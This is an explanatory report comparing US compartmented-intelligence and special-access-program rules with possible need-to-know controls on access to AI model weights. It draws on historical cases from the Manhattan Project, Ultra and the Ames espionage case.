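# Need-to-Know Access to AI Model Weights: Lessons from Compartmented Intelligence and Special Access Programs

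## Model weights, clearances and the need-to-know rule

Under the need-to-know rule, a person may see a secret only if their duties require it, however trustworthy they are. The United States government applies the rule most strictly in two settings. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence about sources and methods. Agencies hold it in formal compartments, which are named bodies of information that only individually approved people may see. Special access programs (SAPs) place tighter limits on a program's secrets than apply to ordinary information of the same classification.

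The main secret of companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model. The government designed its compartments to limit what people know. Can the same system also limit who holds a file, and how much would that hinder the people who work with it?

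### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text by arithmetic. Software breaks the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, converts them into lists of numbers, and multiplies and adds those lists with a fixed set of numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights are close to random before training. During training, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this for weeks or months. The finished model uses the weights for everything it does, but a person would learn almost nothing by reading them.

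Training an AI model is expensive, but running it is cheap. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization that studied how to protect weights from theft, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. At that rate, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Newer models have since overtaken both systems and prices have changed, but the gap between the two costs is still a thief's reason for wanting the weights.

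Besides the weights, the thief needs two things. One is computing power. The other is the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that engineers fix before training starts, and RAND's researchers think an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights themselves. After that the original owner has no say. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts, and none of those controls travels with a stolen copy. Nor can the company call the copy back. By RAND's count, one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly at least once by 2024, and arguably twice. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Once they have done so, guarding any particular copy is pointless, so the question of access arises only for weights that a developer withholds.)

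The size of the file follows from the number of weights. Developers often keep that number to themselves, so take a round figure of one trillion, with one byte of storage for each:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes, or about one terabyte.

One byte per weight is fairly coarse. At two bytes, a common choice, the same model fills two terabytes. RAND also puts the largest models in the terabytes, though it relies on an outside estimate for GPT-4. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, but nobody could memorize the model's weights, since reading them aloud at one per second would take about 31,700 years.

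### Secrets that fit in a head

Much of what an AI company guards is far smaller than its model weights. An algorithmic insight is a technique or know-how that makes models better or cheaper to train, and a colleague can sometimes pass it on in a sentence. The architecture is larger but still small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", in RAND's phrase. It is also hard to confine because so many employees need it, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers trying to make the model run faster. Protecting such knowledge means managing the people who have it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes measures on remote work, travel and communication.

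Model weights might be easier to compartment than the secrets for which the government invented compartments. The best reason to think so is that a company can end someone's access to a file but cannot make them forget what they know. If a company takes an engineer off the list of people approved for a training method, the engineer still knows the method and can use it at the next employer. If it takes the same engineer off the list for the weights, the engineer's access ends, provided no copy has left the building.

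Moving terabytes takes time and leaves traces, so RAND expects the size of the weights to make unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. Few people need to read the weights themselves, since someone who tests a model's answers or builds a product on the model needs only the answers. RAND concludes that most uses do not require flexible read access to the full weights, and that companies could put the weights behind copy-resistant interfaces, which accept questions and return answers without revealing the weights.

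The need-to-know rule is difficult to apply to model weights because the machines that run a model need them too. A chip cannot compute an answer without the weights, or its share of them, in memory. A service with millions of customers therefore runs many copies at once, around the clock, on computers that must stay reachable from the internet. RAND lists this need for constant availability as a serious constraint on how far a commercial company can isolate its models. A classified report can be locked in a safe between readings, but the weights of a popular model are in use all the time in many places, each with technicians who maintain the equipment and software that must be kept up to date.

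### Level, clearance, need to know and compartment

In the United States, presidents rather than Congress set almost all the rules for government secrets. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) names nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as the most notable exception. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs the rest. Most confusion about compartments comes from mixing up four conditions in this system.

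An official assigns information a classification level by judging how much damage its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

A clearance is an official finding, normally made after a background investigation, that a person is trustworthy enough to be eligible for secrets up to a given level. Someone with a Top Secret clearance is also eligible for Secret and Confidential material, but eligibility alone does not give them access to it.

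The Obama administration defined need to know as an official finding that someone must see a particular secret to do, or help with, legitimate government work. Rank and curiosity do not satisfy this requirement. A person can lose their need to know when their job changes, even if their character stays the same.

A compartment is a named body of information with its own list of approved people. Compartments are not ranked, and approval for one gives no right to see another. They make need-to-know decisions more formal. In ordinary classified work, the colleague who holds a document may decide quickly, and perhaps generously, whether someone needs to see it. For a compartment, an official has to approve the person by name, the person is briefed and signs an agreement, and a record of the approval is kept.

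In an invented example, Karen Holt is a Navy analyst who follows merchant shipping in the Baltic and holds a Top Secret clearance. She asks for a Top Secret report, based on satellite photographs, about a missile site in Asia. Her clearance is high enough, but the security officer refuses because her work doesn't require the report. A month later she joins the team that studies the site and does need it. The officer refuses again because the report belongs to TALENT KEYHOLE, a real SCI control system for intelligence from satellites, and nobody has approved her for it yet. She then asks for a second report on the site, marked only Secret, one level below her clearance. The officer refuses that too because it is in the same compartment, though nobody has doubted her trustworthiness at any point.

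The conditions are separate, since the executive order lets officials set some of them aside one at a time. Officials may waive need to know for historians and certain former senior officials, who must still meet the other requirements for access. In an emergency that threatens life, they may instead give classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible for it. In addition to the four conditions, everyone with ordinary access must have signed a nondisclosure agreement.

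### Why SCI is not "above Top Secret"

Unless a statute provides otherwise, officials may use only three terms to identify classified information: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Popular accounts often describe SCI and special access programs as a level "above Top Secret", but no such level exists. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *SCI and SAP annoying acronyms* calls the phrase a "non-sequitur" because a special access program is a protocol for controlling information, not a classification level. The Reporters Committee also points out that the words "sensitive compartmented information" appear nowhere in the 2009 order.

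Information of any classification level can sit inside an SCI control system, as Holt's second report did, and officials who take a Secret report out of its compartment handle it like any other Secret report. Employees can still understandably mistake SCI for a level above Top Secret, partly because people write "TS/SCI" after their names on job sites. According to the Department of Commerce's *Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI)*, the department grants SCI access only to people who have a need to know, already hold a Top Secret clearance and receive a separate approval. In ClearanceJobs' *Upgrading to SCI Access* (2026), a writer who has represented clearance holders for more than 25 years describes the process as often more rigorous than the one for Top Secret, and warns that a nomination for SCI can put an existing clearance at risk.

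Compartments limit the number of people with access, so they exclude even employees who would pass any investigation. An AI company could immediately shorten the list of people who can copy its weights, without learning anything new about their loyalty. If SCI were a higher clearance level, the lesson for a more dangerous model would instead be to investigate employees more thoroughly.

### Holding without knowing

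The 2009 order defines "access" as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". A hypothetical systems administrator at an AI company maintains the servers that store a model's weights. He could copy the file but would learn almost nothing by looking inside it. A researcher at the same company questions the model all day and knows its strengths and failures in detail, but has no means of running it anywhere else. Read literally, the definition fits the researcher better than the administrator, even though the administrator is the one who could give the model away.

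The gap is narrower than this suggests, because the order also contains rules about custody. It counts documentary material in any physical form as information, and it treats physically transferring a secret to an unauthorized recipient as a disclosure. Officials who leave an agency may not take classified material with them, and agencies must control how people use, store, reproduce, transmit and destroy it. These provisions would fairly easily cover a file of weights. The need-to-know test fits badly, because officials applying it decide whether someone needs to know what a document contains. For weights, the useful test is whether someone's work requires the ability to copy the file, and if RAND is right about how people use models, most employees' work does not. That would allow a stricter rule than intelligence agencies can manage, because an analyst like Holt cannot do her work without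 reading the report.

The government's system for classified information would not legally apply to most model weights. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, which ordinarily excludes an AI company's commercial weights. A company that wanted compartments would have to create them through contracts and engineering, without government clearance investigations or the penalties that protect classified information.

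A need-to-know rule for model weights would also inherit a tension that the Obama administration deliberately wrote into its order on classified information. Agencies must prevent unnecessary access to secrets but also make them accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions, because intelligence is useless to an agency whose own analysts can't see it. Some AI staff also need access to do their work. An engineer who wants to make a model run faster may have to change how its weights are stored. A scientist who studies how the model arrives at its answers has to read the weights, or large parts of them, and any company that wants a short access list will have to decide early on whether to include that scientist.

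## Rules on paper: how people enter and leave SCI compartments and special access programs

A named official decides whether someone like that scientist joins a government compartment's list, and whoever asks on the scientist's behalf must give the reason in writing. The procedures are public, and they show fairly exactly what it takes to let one more person in and what has to happen when that person leaves.

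### The texts in force

In 1994, Congress left most of the detail of the rules on access to classified information to the president. The U.S. Code section *Procedures* (2014) gave him 180 days to write rules that would bind every executive department and agency. President Clinton issued them in 1995 as Executive Order 12968, which covers eligibility. The Obama administration's 2009 order, introduced in section 1, sets the current conditions for access. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, publishes that order and may visit agencies to check how they apply it.

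For SCI, the next layer of rules comes from the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies and by law sets uniform standards for SCI access for both officials and contractors' employees. Intelligence Community Directive 703 covers the information, Directive 704 the people who have access to it and Directive 705 the rooms where it is handled. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directives* list still included all three in April 2026. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, has its own three-volume SCI manual. Its *DoW Manuals & Publications* page dates the manual to October 2012 and the latest changes to autumn 2020.

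The rules for special access programs are newer. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) replaced a 2010 directive and incorporated a 2023 memorandum on reforming the programs. The department also issued *DoDI 5205.11* (2024), which covers the programs' management and oversight, and the *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), which gives the procedures that security officers follow day to day.

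### Getting into an SCI compartment

Karen Holt, the invented Navy analyst, already had a Top Secret clearance and a real use for a report in TALENT KEYHOLE when the security officer turned her away. To get her access, her team leader first sends a request to the special security officer, who administers SCI for their command. The request names the compartment, describes the work on the missile site and explains why reports from outside the compartment won't do. Under the 2009 order, agencies must establish a need for access before they start any clearance paperwork. Without that rule, an agency would soon have a pool of cleared employees and be tempted to find uses for them.

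The system needs judgments from two people, because Holt's team leader knows what the work requires but probably nothing about her debts, while the adjudicator, who weighs the results of her background investigation, knows about the debts but not whether a satellite photograph would help her. The head of her intelligence organization is responsible for the result. Directive 703, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013), requires the head of each intelligence organization to appoint a security authority to run the program. The Director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) makes the decisions for Congress, the courts and any executive department without such an authority.

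Holt filled out the Questionnaire for National Security Positions for her Top Secret clearance, and investigators checked her criminal and credit records, asked the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for a name check and talked to people who knew her. Her agency can usually rely on the same file for SCI access. But an adjudicator reads it again with SCI in mind, so a nomination can endanger a clearance someone already holds.

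The standard for this second reading is Directive 704, which the U.S. Army dates to October 1, 2008. It ordinarily limits SCI to United States citizens but allows exceptions when an agency has a compelling need. Nextgov's *Intelligence community gets new reciprocity directive* (2008) reported that the directive would also govern reciprocity, under which one agency accepts another's finding about a person instead of repeating the work. Reciprocity covers only eligibility. If Holt moved to another agency, her new employer could accept that she is trustworthy and still decide that she does not need to see satellite photographs.

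Once the approval arrives, the special security officer tells Holt in general terms that she is about to receive intelligence that needs special protection. She signs Form 4414, the SCI nondisclosure agreement, before she hears more. Directive 703 requires every recipient to sign such an agreement and promise to follow the rules on handling, storing, sharing and destroying the material. The form binds her for life unless the government releases her in writing. She must submit for review anything she plans to publish that touches on SCI, including fiction, and she signs over to the government any money she earns from an unauthorized disclosure.

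The officer reads her in only after that. A read-in is a briefing on what the compartment protects, which facts about the satellites would help an adversary, and how and where she may use the reports. Form 4414 has space to record each compartment with the dates of entry and exit, so a person with access to five compartments signs one agreement with five entries.

The officer also records the read-in on the access list. The intelligence agencies use Scattered Castles, a shared database of clearances and SCI access. A guard or security officer in another building who has never met Holt can look her up and decide whether to admit her to a meeting about the site. Everyone who controls a door or a file can check the same list, and a colleague's belief that she is "probably cleared for this" is not enough to give her access.

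### Working in the compartment and leaving it

Holt may read the report only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), an accredited room or building. Anyone who stores, uses, discusses or processes SCI must do so in one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, sets the same physical and technical requirements for every SCIF in the intelligence agencies, partly so that agencies can use one another's. Besides walls, locks and alarms, accrediting officials may consider the faint signals that computers and cables give off, which a listener outside could in principle pick up. Holt leaves her phone at the door. The computers inside need separate approval under another directive.

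She marks her findings when she writes them up. A banner at the top of a page might read TOP SECRET//TK//NOFORN, which gives the classification level, the control system (TALENT KEYHOLE) and a ban on release to foreign nationals. Each paragraph carries a similar mark, so a later reader can reuse a paragraph marked only Secret without applying the compartment's restrictions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 710* calls for the lowest appropriate classification and the least restrictive controls that suit the information.

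Marking also lets agencies pass on a conclusion without revealing its source. The Director of Central Intelligence (1995), who headed the intelligence agencies before the Director of National Intelligence took over that role, restricted the use of compartmented source information in all finished intelligence publications. Similarly, Directive 703 lets agencies reuse some older reports once they have removed every reference to sources, methods and the agency that produced them. Holt's admiral may therefore learn that the missile site is active without being read in. Section 1 described much the same arrangement for model weights, since most employees need only a model's answers, not the file.

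Once she has access, Holt must report close, continuing or suspicious contact with foreign nationals, though not casual contact, and must normally get approval and a security briefing before private travel abroad. Her agency used to reinvestigate holders of Top Secret clearances every few years. It now relies mainly on continuous vetting, in which computers check government and commercial records for warning signs such as new arrests and debts. Under the 2009 order, agencies must update their standing distribution lists for classified material at least once a year, and recipients must tell the distributor when their status changes. Her agency, the Information Security Oversight Office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence carry out inspections.

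The 2009 order's emergency exception applies to SCI only when there is too little time, generally less than 12 hours, to use the normal channels. Without such an exception, people would be tempted to improvise one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence limits the disclosure to people who need the information and to the length of the emergency, and calls for a report to the originator within 24 hours where possible. The material stays classified throughout.

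After two years Holt goes back to Baltic shipping. Her need to know has ended, so the special security officer reads her out. The officer reminds her of her obligations, she signs the debriefing part of Form 4414, and the officer closes her entry in the database and has her access to the compartment's rooms and computer accounts removed. She keeps her Top Secret clearance. A read-out is routine after a change of job, so it carries no accusation, and a manager can ask for one without starting a quarrel.

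### What a special access program adds

SCI covers only intelligence, so the Navy couldn't put the design of a new torpedo into an SCI compartment. A special access program (SAP) can protect any kind of classified information, including weapons and their technology. The SAP is therefore the closer precedent for an AI company whose main secret is a product its own engineers built.

On paper, the 2009 order makes SAPs hard to create. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only six officials and their principal deputies can create one: the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of the State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. If no statute requires the program, the official must find that the threat to particular information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional, and that the normal criteria for access at the same classification level are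 not enough to protect it. The order limits SAPs to an "absolute minimum", and agency heads must review each one every year. Few security rules punish people for too much secrecy, but under this order an official who creates or continues a program contrary to these requirements risks the same administrative sanctions as one who leaks, from a reprimand to dismissal.

The number of people who will ordinarily have access to a SAP must also be "reasonably small and commensurate with the objective of providing enhanced protection". The order gives no figure, so a program with thousands of members could in principle qualify if its purpose needed them. A manager must still justify the total as well as each name on the list, whereas Directive 703 does not require a justification of the total.

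Suppose now that a SAP is building a decoy against the missiles Holt studied, and its engineers want her advice. The Department of Defense bars people from nominating themselves, so someone who already has access to the program must nominate her. An engineer fills out a program access request describing Holt's qualifications and need to know. Holt answers a pre-screening questionnaire, which must be less than a year old when the request goes in.

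Holt answers "yes" to one question because she is close to her sister's husband, who is Norwegian. A vetting official checks her clearance and paperwork and may recommend a closer look, but cannot reject her. The government manager of the program decides whether it needs her. The program's security officer asks counterintelligence staff for current threat information, weighs the risk and makes a recommendation, but may not base the assessment on nationality alone. An access approval authority, who must be a government employee, decides whether to grant access and must record the reason for any refusal. If Holt had answered "no" to every question, her request would have skipped the counterintelligence inquiry.

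None of these people investigates the candidate again. The department describes the process as a standardized management review on top of the clearance, and the review won't start until the candidate has a final clearance and is enrolled in continuous vetting. If a candidate doesn't meet those conditions, the requester can write a letter of compelling need, which must explain the candidate's unusual skills, the benefit to the program and why nobody else can do the job.

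A refusal for lack of need to know is final, although the requester may try again with a better argument. People who lose access for other reasons may ask for reconsideration. They receive written reasons, the relevant documents as far as the law allows, and a chance to reply in writing, but the manual does not guarantee a hearing. Dayton Daily News' *Air Force ends in-person hearings for 'Special Access Program' appeals* reports that, to save time and money, the Air Force stopped letting people argue their cases in person.

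### Billets, agreements and inventories

The office in charge of a program may also cap its size with billets, which are numbered positions that carry access. The office assigns each billet to an organization and a job. If a program has 60 billets and all are full, Holt waits until somebody leaves or the office agrees to add another. Billets are optional, but where an office uses them, the Department of Defense is strict about the count. Security staff and system administrators take up billets too. A reserve officer who also works for a contractor on the same program takes up two, so that officials can end one kind of access without affecting the other. At an AI company, an informal count of researchers with access to the weights would probably miss the system administrators, who are best placed to copy them.

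Once a billet is free and the request is approved, Holt signs an indoctrination agreement for the program. This agreement is separate from Form 4414 and covers both the program's own requirements and the general ones. After signing, she receives a briefing on the program's critical information. From then on, she may have to take a polygraph. If she refuses, she loses access immediately, though officials may not grant or deny anyone access based solely on a counterintelligence polygraph.

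To keep her SAP access, Holt must also confirm her questionnaire answers or complete a new questionnaire every year. She must give 30 days' notice of private foreign travel, which includes visits to foreign embassies in Washington. If she spends more than 180 days away from her home post, officers read her out unless she needs the access where she is going. The same applies to long medical or parental leave. An AI company could copy this absence rule with a script that disables idle accounts, and would need no legal powers to do it.

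The department keeps close track of accountable items. Officers log each time someone receives, copies, sends or destroys one, and keep a list of everyone who has had access to each Top Secret SAP item. Once a year the custodian and a second person from outside the custodian's chain of supervision check every accountable item by eye, including its page count. Couriers who carry Top Secret SAP material must travel in pairs, an instance of the two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to act together to carry out a sensitive action.

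Most of this bookkeeping does not apply to electronic files on an approved system. They do not need to enter the accountability system, and nobody has to sign a receipt when a colleague sends one electronically. Officers instead restrict access to networks and shared drives that hold Top Secret material, suspend accounts that have gone unused for a set period of at most three months, and log and inventory every portable drive or disk. AI model weights are normally used as files on computers, so the strictest counting rules would apply to a drive that held a copy but not to the copy on the server. A company that wanted equally strict accounting for the server copy would have to design it, perhaps by logging every read of the file.

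SAP material has its own rooms and markings. Officials accredit SAP facilities to the standards of Directive 705, so these facilities closely resemble SCIFs. Since a 2023 policy change, program offices may also allow SAP discussions in the private offices and conference rooms of an ordinary SCIF, provided everyone present has access to the program. A security officer may install rotating lights in a SAP facility to warn occupants that a visitor without access is inside.

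In document markings, the abbreviation SAR, for "special access required", follows the classification level. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5205.07-V4* (2013) gives sample banner and paragraph markings. Another marking, "Handle Via Special Access Channels Only", covers material that isn't SAP information but that officers think is unsafe to release into ordinary channels. The manual acknowledges that this marking "impedes interagency collaboration" and allows the department's central office to remove it when people need to work together.

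When Holt leaves a SAP, the officer asks for her signature and reminds her that the agreement is an enforceable contract, that the information belongs to the government, and that criminal penalties apply. She must return her material and identify every safe to which she had access. If she refuses to sign, the officer debriefs her aloud in front of a witness and records the refusal. If nobody can find her within 30 days, the officers close her access without her and check whether she still holds any material. In every case, the database is updated and security staff cancel any visits she had arranged. These rules explicitly cover people who miss the exit meeting. At a company, a departing engineer who skips that meeting could easily keep credentials that still work.

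### Programs the public doesn't know about

The Defense Department openly admits that some SAPs exist. The details of these acknowledged programs are classified, but their budgets are often public. Even the existence of an unacknowledged program is secret, and its funding may appear in the budget under another heading. Holt could mention an acknowledged program on her résumé, within limits her security officer would explain, but she might have to leave an odd gap for an unacknowledged one. Moving technology from an unacknowledged program into an acknowledged one requires approval from the central office responsible for SAPs or its delegate, because the transfer could reveal that the unacknowledged program exists.

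A waived program is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from the usual reports to Congress. Section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires those reports, and the 2009 order expressly leaves it in force. Each year the secretary must tell the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses how much money the department is requesting for SAPs and describe each program, including its milestones and costs. The secretary must also notify the committees of a new program and wait 30 days before starting it. If the secretary decides that including certain information in a report would harm national security, the secretary may waive the requirement to include it, but must still give the information and the reason for the waiver to the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

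Even the most closely held military program is known to a few people outside the executive branch, who can hold closed hearings and refuse to fund it. The Department of Defense handles its dealings with Congress on SAPs through one central office, which also checks that congressional offices storing SAP material follow the same security rules as everyone else. A short access list can exclude people who would object to what happens inside a program, as well as spies. An AI company that built an equally tight compartment around its weights would have no counterpart to the congressional committees unless it chose to create one or a law required it.

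### When the secret sits in a company

Private firms build many of the things that SAPs protect, so the government has long experience of running compartments on contractors' premises. A firm needs a clearance for its facility as well as for its people. Its contract includes a security specification, DD Form 254, with an addendum that lists the only programs its staff may enter. A contractor may nominate its own engineers and employ its own SAP security officer, but a government employee must approve access. A prime contractor also needs a government security officer's approval before it releases any SAP information to a subcontractor.

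Before a firm under foreign ownership, control or influence can get access to SCI, the agency that wants to hire it must also determine that giving it access serves the national interest, and the Director of National Intelligence must agree. When a SAP contract ends, the firm inventories what it holds, returns or disposes of it, and keeps nothing without written permission.

Government inspectors visit at least every two years and may come unannounced, and the firm must inspect itself every year. Inspectors use four ratings, from "commendable" to "unsatisfactory". An unsatisfactory rating in any area immediately halts work in that area until the firm fixes the problem or the program office allows work to continue. This is a serious threat to a business, which must keep paying its staff while the project is stopped.

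Contractors accept these rules because the government is the customer and owns the secret. The company that develops a commercial model owns its weights, and the government isn't the customer, so no outsider can halt the work unless a contract or law authorizes it. The company would also be approving its own access requests. The closest substitute for outside approval would be to leave these decisions to a security office that doesn't report to the managers who want the model finished.

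### The three systems side by side

| | Ordinary classified information | SCI | Special access program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency head or a delegate finds the person eligible; the holder of the information judges need to know | The head of the intelligence organization or a delegate; the CIA Director for Congress, the courts and some departments | An access approval authority, who must be a government employee |
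| What the person signs | Standard Form 312, a general nondisclosure agreement | Form 4414, with an entry for each compartment | An indoctrination agreement covering the program's own requirements |
| Whether numbers are capped | No cap; numbers must fit the agency's needs | No general cap; each person needs approval for each compartment | Numbers must be "reasonably small"; billets or quotas may set a maximum |
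| Where work happens | On official premises with approved storage | In an accredited SCIF | In an accredited SAP facility, or in a SCIF that the program office accepts |
| Who audits | The agency and the Information Security Oversight Office | The same two, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | The program's officers every year and outside inspectors at least every two years; the Information Security Oversight Office; Congress receives reports |

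Of the rules in the table, only billets can stop an access list from growing when there is a good reason to add each new person. Officials judge need to know one request at a time, so a hundred sound requests add a hundred people. But billets can also keep out someone the program needs. Officials know this and can get around their own cap by adding billets, so how firmly the cap holds depends on the office that administers it.

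The table does not show the limits on the Information Security Oversight Office's role in auditing SAPs. Its director has a right to access every program, but an agency head may restrict that access to the director and one colleague, or to the director alone for extraordinarily sensitive programs. One person can confirm that a program exists and that its paperwork is in order, but checking a large access list name by name would take a team.

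### What the rules take for granted

Because Holt answered "yes" to one question, her request went through an engineer, a vetting official, a program manager, a security officer and an approval authority, with counterintelligence staff advising. Each of them needs time and training. The Department of Defense requires special training for vetting officials and yearly training for approval authorities, and government facilities need a full-time SAP security officer. The rules depend on having enough of these people, and on their knowing the work well enough to tell a real need from a well-written request. A young company would have to hire them or turn engineers into part-time security officers, who might well approve whatever their colleagues asked for.

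The rules also rely on punishment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) surveys the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for unauthorized disclosure. Under the Espionage Act, a person who unlawfully passes on national defense information can spend up to ten years in prison. Under the 2009 order, even an official who discloses a secret through negligence can face administrative sanctions, including loss of pay, access or the job. Most people who sign Form 4414 will never face any of these penalties, but the threat gives them a reason to keep a promise that lasts for life. However the law treats private weights, a company's agreement is a contract, which it enforces by dismissing people and suing them.

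The state's power to investigate people is harder to replace. Much of what the officers know about Holt comes from records and agencies that a company cannot consult on its own authority. A private employer can check references, look up criminal convictions and, with consent, see a credit report. It cannot ask a counterintelligence service whether a foreign government has taken an interest in an applicant's brother-in-law, and it has no right to an FBI name check. The Defense Department considers an investigation without that name check to have a "significant gap", so by its standard every background check an AI company can run by itself has one.

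## Case reports: what compartments did and did not stop, from the Manhattan Project to 2023

Spies and leakers have got past the required background investigations, nondisclosure agreements and access lists, and in several cases an official inquiry later published how they did it. Because inquiries open after something has gone wrong, the record covers failures much more fully than the years in which a compartment worked.

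### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves ran the American program to build an atomic bomb during World War II, and only he knew all of it. According to the Nuclear Museum, supervisors told workers only what they needed to know, and workers could not discuss their jobs with anyone else. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. A spy or careless talker at one plant could then reveal only that plant's part of the work. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tens of thousands of people worked on separating the rare, explosive form of uranium from the common one, most without knowing what it was for.

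The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bomb, refused to divide its scientists into compartments. He insisted on a weekly colloquium and other exchanges between groups because he thought the scientists could not solve the hardest problems without them. This exception covered only the laboratory's senior scientists and did not extend outside the site, and the army censored residents' mail.

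Open discussion at Los Alamos combined with secrecy at Oak Ridge nearly caused an accident. Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that Los Alamos kept sending Oak Ridge instructions for measuring the purity of its uranium, but Oak Ridge kept measuring it incorrectly. The physicist Emilio Segrè asked to visit. The army resisted because its policy was to keep what Los Alamos knew at Los Alamos. When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They saw no reason not to. Army officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold a dangerous amount, but they did not know that a far smaller amount is dangerous in water.

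Oppenheimer had two groups calculate safe quantities, and Feynman, then a young theorist, took the results to Oak Ridge. A colonel there wanted him to hand over safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that people could not follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. The colonel thought for about five minutes and agreed. The engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

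Feynman told this story long afterwards, for laughs and with himself as the hero. His claim that the plant would have blown up is probably too strong, because accidents of this kind usually produce a deadly burst of radiation rather than a bomb-like explosion. But the mistake is easy to believe. The officers who decided what Oak Ridge needed to know did not know the fact about water themselves, so they could not see that the plant needed it. The historian Alex Wellerstein also writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that compartments caused practical problems for the people who ran Oak Ridge.

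Feynman also credits openness with speeding up calculations. The army had sent young technicians to run the laboratory's calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work to them, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. But Feynman had also just replaced a leader who had stopped supervising, and the group began to run several problems through the machines at once, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the explanation.

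The worst leaks came from people with authorized access. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, worked on uranium separation in New York before joining the theoretical division at Los Alamos in 1944, so his job gave him access to two parts of the project. He gave Soviet intelligence detailed notes on the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American who arrived at Los Alamos at 18, gave the Soviets a separate account of it. Stricter compartments within the laboratory might have kept Hall, a junior experimenter, from learning much beyond his own group's work, but they would have kept less from Fuchs, who needed the design for his calculations. Feynman lived in the same dormitory as Fuchs and once borrowed the car Fuchs used to carry secrets to Santa Fe, but did not suspect him.

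American codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall years later from wartime Soviet cables; access lists had exposed neither man. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and spent nine years in a British prison. The FBI questioned Hall but never charged him, and the public learned about him only in the 1990s. Groves's officers had taken the British government's word that Fuchs was reliable. Fuchs did need the information, so the weak point had been the assessment of his reliability. After his confession, Britain tightened its clearance process by introducing "positive vetting", a deeper background inquiry for people in its most sensitive posts.

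Feynman also writes in his memoir that, after the war, armed guards watched the vault that held the laboratory's secret documents. The official who decided which documents to declassify got tired of running to the vault, so he had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman opened the cabinets one Saturday when he needed some material. An AI company that guards its main store of weights has the same problem if an engineer makes a working copy for convenience.

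### Ultra

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from Germany's most secret radio messages. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house northwest of London, were reading some of those messages by 1940. If the Germans had found out, they could have changed their cipher machines. By the end of the war, several thousand people worked there, most of them on one small stage of the process. But the intelligence was useful only if it reached generals in the field, who might talk about it or act on it too obviously.

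Frederick Winterbotham, a Royal Air Force officer in the British secret service, organized special liaison units to deliver Ultra intelligence. Each was a small team of cipher and radio operators under an officer, attached to a headquarters but outside its chain of command. The team received messages over its own link, deciphered them and showed them only to the commanders and staff officers on an approved list. The liaison officer then took each message back and destroyed it. Commanders could not act on Ultra if the action would give the source away. Before an attack on a supply convoy, for example, a reconnaissance aircraft might fly where the enemy could see it, so that the Germans would blame the aircraft.

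The arrangement seems to have worked. Germany used Enigma, its main cipher machine, until the end of the war, and most of the British public first heard of the secret from Winterbotham's book, *The Ultra Secret*, in 1974. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the liaison units. German investigators looked into suspicious losses more than once and wrongly concluded that their ciphers were sound, so their overconfidence also helped.

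The British hid Ultra from Germany and from the public for decades, but Ultra also leaked to the Soviet Union through an insider. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, gave deciphered messages to the Soviets, who had their own reasons to keep quiet about them.

The liaison units also treated their technicians as part of the compartment. The operators who handled the messages were approved to see them and answered to the unit, not to the headquarters they served. American commands received Ultra through similar officers, forerunners of the special security officer who read Karen Holt in.

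### Aldrich Ames and the list of 198

In September 1983 the CIA put Aldrich Ames in charge of the branch that checked whether its Soviet agents were genuine and whether Moscow had found them out. The job gave him access to all CIA operations involving Soviet intelligence officers. When he told the agency that he planned to marry a Colombian, counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive post. A senior official agreed, but Ames stayed in the job. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) is the fullest public account of what followed.

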